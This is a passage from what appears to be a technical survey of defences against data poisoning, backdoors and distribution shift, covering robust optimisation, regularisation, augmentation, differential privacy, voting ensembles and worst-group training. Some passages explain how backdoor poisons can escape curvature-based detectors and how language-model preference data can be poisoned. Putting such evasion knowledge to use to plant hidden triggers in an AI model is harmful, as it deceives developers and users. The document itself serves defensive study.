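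choose the f that minimises the largest value of R_Q(f) for Q in U

In practice U often contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. The method seems to suit both problems, since U could include clean distributions close to a poisoned one as well as possible deployment distributions. Blanchet and colleagues argue that the two call for opposite strategies. A shift happens after the developer has chosen the model, so the developer should prepare for the worst. Poisoning happens before, so the developer can look for the most plausible clean distribution behind the data and fit that. This optimistic approach minimises over the model and the distribution together:

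choose the f and the Q in U that together minimise R_Q(f)

Suppose 90% of training examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10% have a loss of 2. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is 0.29. A pessimistic method that can double the weight of the hard examples minimises 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.48 instead. An optimistic method that can discard a tenth of the data drops the hard examples and minimises 0.1. The losses alone do not show which method is right, because that depends on why the examples are hard. If they are dark tissue slides, the pessimistic method is right, and the optimistic one discards the examples that represent the patients most at risk in the next hospital. If they are poisoned, the pessimistic method gives the attacker more influence.

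*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the term "distributional robustness" to robust statistics, the field of Huber's work on contaminated data, and notes that the optimistic version of distributionally robust optimisation recovers many of that field's estimators. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) models contamination before training and shift after it in a single optimisation problem. Under standard assumptions about the loss and the clean data, this problem reduces to a convex one, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.

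### One loss for three kinds of error

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) applies the pessimistic approach to poisoning as well. Its loss has three settings: α is the largest fraction of the training data that may be poisoned, 𝒩 is the set of changes an attacker may make to inputs at test time, and r allows for sampling error, the difference between a finite training set and its source. Training minimises the worst average loss over U, the set of all test distributions that could have led to the observed data within these limits.

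For each group of training images, the program first alters every image within 𝒩 to raise its loss, as in adversarial training. It then solves a small optimisation problem that gives more weight to examples with high losses. The α part moves up to a fraction α of the total weight onto the worst example. With α = 0.1, the ten examples above would again give 0.48. The method allows for the possibility that poisoned examples have replaced difficult clean ones, without identifying which examples are poisoned.

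Bennouna and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−rn + constant), this loss is at least as large as the true test loss for every setting of the weights. The guarantee holds if the poison rate is below α and the test-time changes stay within 𝒩. If 𝒩 allows only faint changes, the guarantee would not cover a backdoor trigger such as a Post-it note.

The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, as average error in per cent. The last two columns come from networks trained on a quarter of the data with 10% of the labels flipped at random.

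| Training method | No corruption | Altered test images | Flipped labels | Flipped labels and altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 52.2 |
| Adversarial | 10.6 | 20.2 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| Combined loss | 9.0 | 18.5 | 25.3 | 36.6 |

The combined loss had the lowest error of these methods in every column, and it also beat a combination of separate defences against poisoning and test-time changes. But random flips are the mildest form of poisoning, and Bennouna and colleagues did not test backdoors or natural shifts such as a change of hospital.

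They call the extra computation negligible, which is true only compared with adversarial training. One pass through CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took 0.24 minutes with ordinary training, 2.60 with adversarial training and 2.75 with the combined loss, so the full method took more than eleven times as long as ordinary training. On a larger image dataset, the same network took a little under twice as long.

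The method can also reduce accuracy if α is much larger than the true poison rate, because the model is then trained to withstand damage that never happened. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this trade-off between robustness to shift and performance on the original distribution as a fundamental challenge. Bennouna and colleagues chose their settings by testing on held-out training data. That works when the held-out data reflect the damage, but a developer worried about an unseen hospital or an unknown trigger has to choose U largely by judgement.

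## Regularisation against poisoning

To train for the worst distribution in a set, a developer must decide which distributions the set contains. With ordinary regularisation, the developer only decides how strongly to steer training away from some of the functions that would fit the data. Regularisation can hinder an attacker because poisoned examples have no effect until training fits them. If fitting them takes large weights, long training or predictions that differ sharply between similar inputs, a regulariser that discourages any of these also makes the poison harder to fit. It makes unusual but genuine examples harder to fit for the same reason, so some loss of accuracy is likely.

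### How a penalty dilutes poison

The L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the penalty's strength. This limits how much a few examples can change the weights, including the weight a backdoor relies on in an otherwise unused direction.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculates the effect for kernel ridge regression, which combines a squared loss with an L2 penalty, and treats it as an exact model of very wide networks. (The match is exact only in the limit of infinite width, when a network's internal features hardly change during training.) A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar the model takes two inputs to be. The prediction for an input x is a weighted sum over the n training examples:

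f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

Training picks the coefficients so that f(xᵢ) + nλaᵢ = yᵢ for every training example i. Suppose the attacker adds m identical poisons with the label 1, in a region where the clean examples have no influence, and set the kernel values there to 1. Each poison gets the same coefficient a, so the prediction at the poisons is ma, and the condition becomes ma + nλa = 1. The poisons therefore shift the prediction on a triggered input by

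ma = m/(nλ + m)

With nλ = 10, ten poisons give a shift of 0.5 and a hundred give 0.91. With nλ = 100, it takes a hundred poisons to reach 0.5. The penalty increases the number of poisons needed for a given shift but never rules out the attack. That number grows in proportion to n if λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, but stays constant if nλ is fixed instead. The

 constant number is closer to what Souly and colleagues found for language models.

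The clean examples drop out of the formula because they have no influence near the trigger. This assumes that the model has spare memorisation capacity.

Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every example, has a similar effect in this model. Without a penalty, gradient descent for a time t produces a shift of 1 − e^(−mt/n). With ten poisons, the shift is 0.63 if n/t = 10 and about 0.10 if n/t = 100, so n/t limits the shift in roughly the same way as nλ. Early stopping hinders poison that the network fits late. It helps much less against a conspicuous trigger, which a network may learn early, as it does other easy shortcuts.

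### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Earlier experiments found little benefit from L2 penalties. Xiao and colleagues (2015) reported that linear classifiers were very vulnerable to attacks on overall accuracy with every type of penalty they tried, although L2 did slightly better than the others. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) objected that these experiments kept λ constant however much poison the attacker added. A developer who tunes λ would choose a different value once the data were poisoned.

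*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) tested this more fully on three two-class image tasks, with 5,000 training images each. The models were logistic regression and small networks with two hidden layers. The developer had 500 or 1,000 trusted images and chose λ to minimise the loss on them. The attacker knew everything, including the trusted images, and poisoned up to 35% of the training data to maximise that loss.

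Without a penalty, test error rose sharply as the attacker added poison. For logistic regression, the same happened with a λ tuned on clean data, which may explain the earlier pessimism about regularisation. A very large λ kept the error steady under attack but made the models less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. When λ was chosen on the trusted images, error rose moderately under attack and did not rise without one. The chosen λ increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Regularisation made a bigger difference to the networks than to logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to move the decision boundary.

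This result depends on having trusted data. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training set into one part for training and another for checking, would leave poison in every split. But more trusted data did not always help, because in this worst case the attacker could use the extra images too.

These experiments covered only attacks on overall accuracy, and there is good reason to doubt that the method would work against backdoors. The method raises λ because poison increases the loss on trusted images. A backdoor hardly changes that loss, so the developer would have no reason to choose a stronger penalty. *Mithridates* (2023) addresses this by having developers plant a simple backdoor in their own data and search for training settings that resist it. If they plant too much, the settings that resist it also greatly reduce accuracy on the main task.

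### Poison on level ground

Some defences look for signs of a backdoor in the input curvature, which describes how the loss bends as the input changes. If adding a trigger changes the prediction abruptly, the loss should bend most sharply in the direction of the trigger. Granziol shows that a poison can be effective without making the loss bend this way.

Take a Gaussian kernel, k = e^(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. The part of the curvature that singles out the trigger is the squared slope of the prediction, which equals

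(r²/ℓ⁴) × [shift in the prediction]²

where r is now the distance from the triggered input to the poisons. With ten poisons, nλ = 10 and ℓ = 1, a triggered input at a distance of 1 has a shift of 0.30 and a squared slope of 0.092. At a distance of 0.1, the shift grows to 0.50 but the squared slope falls to 0.0025. The poisons raise a hill in the prediction function, and an input that almost coincides with them sits near the top, where the ground is high but level. (The hill still bends at its top, and Granziol's calculation leaves this out. With this kernel, though, it bends about equally in every direction there, so the bend would not point to the trigger.) Linear models have no such hiding place, because their slope is the same everywhere.

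Granziol argues that triggered images almost coincide with the poisons in the features computed by the network's last layers, even though two photographs with the same sticker may be far apart as pixels. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poison, clean images from the other nine classes were on average 5.1 to 6.2 units from the centre of the target class in these features. Adding the trigger reduced the distance to between 1.1 and 1.8. The triggered images still had some spread, and Granziol did not work out how much this affects the theory.

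The predicted lag between effect and visibility appeared in experiments. As the poison rate rose, the attack began to succeed before the trigger showed up in the direction of greatest curvature. In some networks the trigger showed up mainly in the second or third direction, so a detector that checked only the first could miss it.

### A penalty on the input gradient

Granziol's proposed defence is a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Training minimises

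[loss] + (κ/2) × [squared length of the input gradient]

where κ sets the strength. This hinders the trigger itself, since a backdoor needs a small change in the input to cause a large change in the prediction. Ordinary adversarial training has a related effect. For small changes of size ρ, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ρ times the length of the same gradient.

In the kernel model, the penalty acts like an increase in the length scale ℓ. Granziol says that this makes it harder for a triggered input to count as a near-copy of the poisons. That seems backwards, because a near-copy is an input for which r is much smaller than ℓ, and a larger ℓ makes this condition easier to meet. The same model suggests a better explanation, which is that a larger ℓ also makes the triggered image similar to clean images of the same object, which have the correct label. Suppose there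 are ten poisons with label 1 and a hundred such clean images with label 0, and all the kernel values among them are close to 1. With nλ = 10, the prediction on the triggered image is 10/(10 + 110), or about 0.08, compared with 0.5 when the clean images were too far away to matter.

The loss of accuracy has the same cause. A model that cannot distinguish an image with a small sticker from the same image without it will also struggle to distinguish two classes that differ in an equally small detail. Granziol proves that, as κ rises, the model's capacity to fit data falls and its error on the training labels grows. The paper concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without reducing the model's expressive power, but the proof covers only this penalty.

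### Tests on CIFAR, and the effect of longer training

Granziol tested the penalty on 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a small L-shaped trigger. Data augmentation (random crops and flips) did not protect the networks by itself, but when it was combined with the gradient penalty, the attacker needed a much higher poison rate. Crops and flips move the trigger around, so the network cannot rely on finding it in one place. A stronger penalty always lowered test accuracy. When the trigger was instead a slight warping of the whole image, the penalty again reduced attack success by more than it reduced accuracy.

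The paper gives conflicting messages about longer training. Its introduction says that it improves the trade-off between safety and accuracy, and its conclusion recommends combining it with the penalty and augmentation, but the results section says that it also makes the poison more effective. The percentages below are for networks trained with augmentation and a poison rate of 2%. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

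| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

At the strongest setting, longer training raised accuracy by 3.9 points (about 2% according to the text) and attack success by 64 points. It improved the trade-off between the two only slightly. Among networks with attack success of about 82%, the longer run was 1.4 points more accurate, while at about 71% the two runs were almost equally accurate. No network trained for 450 epochs in this comparison was safe. Only one of the six networks resisted the attack, and it was also the least accurate.

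The table is only indirect evidence for early stopping, because the step-size schedule was stretched to fit the length of each run. A 90-epoch run therefore differs from the first 90 epochs of a 450-epoch run.

### Stronger augmentation

Other researchers have had more success with stronger augmentation alone. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image onto another. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports that both weakened poisoning without lowering accuracy. CutMix greatly reduced the success of a backdoor attack and raised validation accuracy by 9%.

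This doesn't contradict Granziol's result, because crops and flips usually leave the trigger in the image, and the trigger still predicts the attacker's label. Pasting in patches from other images trains the network to rely less on any small patch when it labels the whole image, which weakens the association the attacker is trying to plant.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels on 5% of the training images. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 69.9% of triggered images when the trigger was a patch of noise and 79.7% when it was a Firefox logo. Pasting in patches from other training images, which the paper treats as equivalent to CutMix, reduced both rates to about 26%. Accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point and training took no longer. Pasting in patches of random noise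 worked almost as well against the noise trigger (29.8%) but left the logo at 66.1%, so the choice of patches matters.

### Rehearsing the attack

The main proposal in the same paper is a form of adversarial training that simulates a poisoning attack at every training step. The training program splits each batch into poisons and targets. Using a few steps of an attack such as gradient matching, it makes small changes to the poisons that would push the network towards wrong answers on the targets, rather than altering each image to raise its own loss. It then trains the network on all the images with their original labels. This makes it harder for poisoned examples to change the network's answer on a target, because the network is repeatedly trained to classify targets correctly despite the poison.

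For networks trained from scratch, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%. It also worked against attacks not used in its training, cutting the success rate of the MetaPoison attack from 69.5% to 10%. The attackers knew about the defence and prepared their poison on a network trained in the same way. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true success rate behind the 0% result could be as high as about 14%.

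The next table compares defences in a harder setting, where the developer retrains only the last layer of a network and the attacker can make larger changes to 1% of the images. Differentially private training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, which hinders any attack that depends on a few influential examples. The filter removes images whose features look suspicious.

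| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.0 | 8 |
| Differentially private training, highest noise | 85 | 69.8 | 8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, smaller changes | 5 | 77.8 | 42 |
| Rehearsed poisoning, half of each batch | 70 | 89.8 | 35 |
| Rehearsed poisoning, three quarters of each batch | 10 | 88.6 | 40 |
| Filter (spectral signatures) | 0 | 92.1 | 9 |

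Rehearsal gave nearly the same protection as ordinary adversarial training and reduced accuracy far less. The filter did better than either, but it had been given the exact number of poisoned images. In the tests with small triggers, it and two other filters were almost useless, leaving attack success at 68% or more. Rehearsal looks like the better choice when a developer doesn't know what kind of attack to expect and can accept a fivefold increase in training time.

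### What a privacy guarantee bounds

None of the defences so far comes with a guarantee for deep networks. Differential privacy does. Its original purpose was to stop a model from revealing whether any particular person's data had been used to train it. Let b be the privacy parameter (usually written ε, which here stands for the poison rate). A randomised training procedure is differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

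P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^b × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derive a limit on poisoning from this. Each example an attacker changes multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^b, so changing k examples multiplies it by at most e^(kb). With b = 1, one changed example can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and ten can make it at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. For ten changes, the guarantee therefore allows an outcome with a probability of one in a million on clean data to reach 2.2%. With b = 0.1, the factor is only 2.7 for ten examples, but 22,000 for a hundred.

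Private training of deep networks usually gives a weaker guarantee, with a small constant δ added to the right-hand side. Even with δ = 0.00001 and b = 1, ten changed examples could raise the probability of an outcome from zero on clean data to almost 13%.

These are limits on what any attacker could achieve, and real attacks may fall well short of them. Ma and colleagues' own attacks fell short, though they became effective once the attacker could change enough examples. But a guarantee strong enough to be useful against hundreds of poisons requires a very small b, and so a lot of noise. In Geiping and colleagues' comparison, the highest noise level reduced accuracy by 22 points and stopped only 15% of attacks.

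### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also get a guarantee against poisoning without regularisation. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many separate parts, using only the content of that example. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every input. An inserted example can affect only the model trained on its part, and that model has only one vote, however badly it overfits the poison.

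Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, 150 for "stop sign" and 100 for "speed limit". Each inserted poison can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 50 by two. No set of 24 insertions can therefore change the result, however they are designed, but 25 could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so it may corrupt two models, and the certificate covers only half as many alterations as insertions.

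For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could certify the prediction against more than 500 insertions or deletions in the training data on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower because that task needs more data. Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes but makes each model less accurate, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on a small part of the data is poor. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and the CIFAR-10 figure rises to more than 300.

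According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled the models without poisoned data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the most poisoned examples any method can tolerate is of the order of N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If this is right, voting among models that learn from as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best achievable defence, and the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs would grow with the dataset.

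### Language models

There is little evidence about any of these methods at the scale of language models. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' largest network had fewer than 200,000 weights. Granziol tested image classifiers, as did Geiping and colleagues. Differential privacy has had one discouraging test. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that poisons a model so that it memorises other people's sensitive training records, and reports that differential privacy "as currently deployed" did not stop it. A strict enough privacy guarantee should limit this kind of leak, since the definition of differential privacy covers every training set, including a poisoned one. The failure is therefore probably due more to the settings in use than to the definition.

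Voting among separately trained models is the most advanced of these defences. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 training examples evenly among 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy to choose the right software tool for a request. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool. This doesn't guarantee that the choice is right, and the models were correct 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel removes the delay but requires more hardware.

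Longer text is harder to certify, because one changed word affects all the words after it. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on people's preferences between answers. Simple voting guaranteed, on average, only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single changed example. In practice, voting protected the models much better than this guarantee. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting cut the highest success rate from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7%.

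All the voters started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be present in every one, and the certificates do not cover it. To protect against poisoned web text, a developer would have to pretrain each voter separately on a fraction of the text, and a language model trained on far less text is much less capable.

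## Regularisation under distribution shift

Deployment error is the sum of the in-distribution error, R_P(f), and the shift gap. A regulariser that lowers R_P(f) therefore reduces deployment error unless it widens the gap by at least as much. Such regularisers usually do help, since regularisation moved Miller and colleagues' models along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift. To improve accuracy under shift by more than that line predicts, a regulariser has to discourage reliance on the features that the shift will change. An L2 penalty discourages reliance on features that need large weights, and those may be the reliable ones.

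Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, a shape feature always equals y, and a background feature equals 3y in 95% of training examples and −3y in the rest. A linear model minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of its weights. With plenty of data, this gives

shape weight = (1.71 + λ)/D

background weight = 2.7λ/D

where D = (1 + λ)(9 + λ) − 7.29. Without a penalty, the background gets no weight. Once λ exceeds about 0.24, the background outweighs shape on every exception. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 95% on P, and to 50% in a deployment where the background is uninformative. The penalty favours the background because a feature with larger values can do the same work with a smaller weight. If the background feature had a size of 0.3 instead of 3, no value of λ would cause these errors.

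### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this kind of shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land, and the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on the matching background. The four groups in the 4,795 training images are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A network's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

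Worst-group training minimises the largest average loss of any group instead of the overall average. It is distributionally robust optimisation in which U contains every possible mixture of the groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest group risk. The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and takes larger steps on examples from groups with high weights. Training requires a group label for each example, but the finished network does not use these labels.

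The researchers also used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In their third dataset, MultiNLI, a language model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Regularisation | Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
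|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Worst-group | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Ordinary | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong L2 | Worst-group | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Worst-group | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, the networks fitted almost every training example. When training loss is zero, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both zero, so the same network is optimal for both objectives. This explains why worst-group training achieved so little on CelebA and MultiNLI. It still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, though Sagawa and colleagues describe it as performing similarly to training on the average loss. The two methods can arrive at different networks even if both reach zero training loss.

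Strong regularisation (an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, or early stopping after far fewer passes through the data) keeps the network from fitting every training example, so which examples it gets wrong depends on the training objective. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training sacrificed accuracy on the smaller groups and classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for worst-group training. Regularisation also narrowed the generalisation gap within each group, so worst-group training kept most of its accuracy on the test set. However, a stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

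Small groups still had larger generalisation gaps. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore minimised the largest value of

[training loss on group g] + C/√n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. At C = 2, the best setting they found, the extra term is 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, which pushes training to fit the small group more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

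The groups do not have to be exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that a program can guess the training groups inaccurately without much harm, as long as tuning uses worst-group loss on validation data.

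Regularisation was again needed in a language model with 3 billion parameters. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which gives extra weight to groups whose loss stays high, worked best with a strong L2 penalty. Strengthening the penalty narrowed the range of validation losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly halving the spread.

### Balancing the data instead

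The gains from worst-group training look smaller against a well-tuned baseline. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the earlier table.

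They also tried discarding data at random until all the groups were the same size. On Waterbirds this left 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%. The next table shows averages over the three datasets above and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The last column gives the loss with only a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping.

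| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Loss with weak regularisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Sampling small groups more often | 78.4 | 12.0 |
| Discarding data to balance groups | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| Worst-group training | 80.5 | 10.3 |

Discarding data needs little regularisation to be effective because it changes which solutions fit the training set best. Repeating or reweighting examples does not move the maximum-margin solution that an unregularised linear classifier approaches during training, but deleting examples can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for such classifiers, discarding data to balance the groups lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group contains more of these examples than a small one, and they have the most influence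 on the decision boundary.

Worst-group training was still clearly ahead on MultiNLI, at 78.0% against 69.6% for the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut there is mild, since few sentences contain the negation words, and that discarding most of the data lowers accuracy by more than removing the shortcut raises it. Every method depended on group labels in the validation set. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points. The labels therefore seem to matter more for choosing the regularisation than for training.

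### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and tested them on birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land reached 94% on grey backgrounds, though only 38.4% on the original test.

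This suggests that much of the damage is in the last layer, which puts too much weight on background features. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are close to those of worst-group training, and the retraining took only a few minutes of computation. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets.

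The network does not always learn the reliable feature, so last-layer retraining cannot always recover it. In paired images like those of Shah and colleagues, the reliable feature was hard to extract when it was much more complex than the simple feature and the simple feature always matched the label. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts.

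Later work had reported gains from retraining the last layer even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training set, which would have made group labels unnecessary. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes these gains to better group balance. With group proportions controlled, retraining beat ordinary training only if the new data were better balanced than the old. The earlier successes had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by balancing the classes or giving more weight to examples the network got wrong. The results did not support the initial hypothesis that gradient descent was steering the new layer towards a large-margin solution. The layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual training, and the margins predicted group accuracy poorly. The gains therefore come from information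 about the exceptions, which the implicit regularisation of gradient descent does not supply.

### Domains absent from training

All these methods assume that the training data include every group that matters in deployment. Domain generalisation drops this assumption. Many specialised methods for it train on labelled data from several domains, such as picture styles, and add a penalty that favours whatever stays constant across them. For example, invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same last layer is best in every domain. CORAL penalises differences in feature statistics between domains.

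In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a benchmark that tunes and tests every method in the same way. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), they compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and found that most of the earlier reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. In the usual protocol, which *DGSAM* (2025) follows, the developer trains a model on all domains but one, chooses settings with validation data from the training domains, and tests on the domain left out.

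Later results are more mixed, but ordinary training has remained hard to beat. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ordinary training, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also found that invariance methods did poorly on real datasets. Its own method did better on them, but the paper chose that method's settings using validation data from the test domain, which a developer building a model for an unknown hospital would not have.

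A method's gain can also depend on how much of the network the developer trains. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three benchmarks when the pretrained network was frozen. When the experimenters trained the whole network and tested on photographs, the method scored 95.0%, against 95.1% for ordinary training.

### Protection against label noise

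Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked for conditions under which the specialised methods should win, and found one in label noise. Suppose that a shape classifier is right on all correctly labelled examples, that the background agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of them, and that a fraction η of the n training labels are then flipped at random. A network that relies on shape must memorise the ηn wrong labels. One that relies on the background must memorise the examples where the background disagrees with the recorded label, and there are

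n × [γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]

of these. The difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), which shrinks as noise increases. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.95, relying on the background means memorising 50 more examples than relying on shape when there is no noise, 30 more when η = 0.2 and 10 more when η = 0.4. Memorising takes larger weights, and gradient descent favours solutions with small weights. If the background is easier to use than shape, enough noise therefore tips the balance towards the background.

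Qiao and Low show that invariant risk minimisation, worst-group training and a related method resist this effect, and all three helped in synthetic experiments with strong shortcuts and substantial noise. On real datasets with added noise, however, none had a clear advantage over ordinary training. They conjecture that shortcuts cause less trouble in practice than in theory. Unlike in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, more data reduced all test errors even with noisy labels, because the shift did not affect the nuisance features that a network uses for memorising.

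### Flat solutions

Other regularisers favour solutions based on how the training loss changes around them. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. For example, suppose a model with a single weight has two minima, and changing the weight by w gives a loss of 50w² around the first and ½w² around the second. Both minima have zero loss, but a change of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.5 around the sharper one and only 0.005 around the flatter one.

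Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, set out its two steps. With g as the gradient at the current weights w, the training program first climbs a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then applies the gradient from that point to the original weights:

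w′ = w + ρ × g/‖g‖

new w = w − η × [gradient at w′]

where η is now the step size. Weight averaging pursues the same goal more cheaply. Gradient descent on small batches keeps bouncing between the sides of a valley, so the average of the weights it passes through tends to lie nearer the middle. One version, SWAD, averages the weights from many closely spaced training steps.

Flatness might help under distribution shift because the loss rises less when the shift moves the bottom of the valley. If the bottom moves by 0.1, the loss at the old weights rises to 0.5 in the sharp valley and 0.005 in the flat one. This argument works for shifts that resemble a small change to the weights. In a linear model, increasing a feature by 5% has the same effect as increasing its weight by 5%. Reversing a shortcut has the same effect as reversing the sign of its weight, which is a small change only if the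 model hardly used the shortcut.

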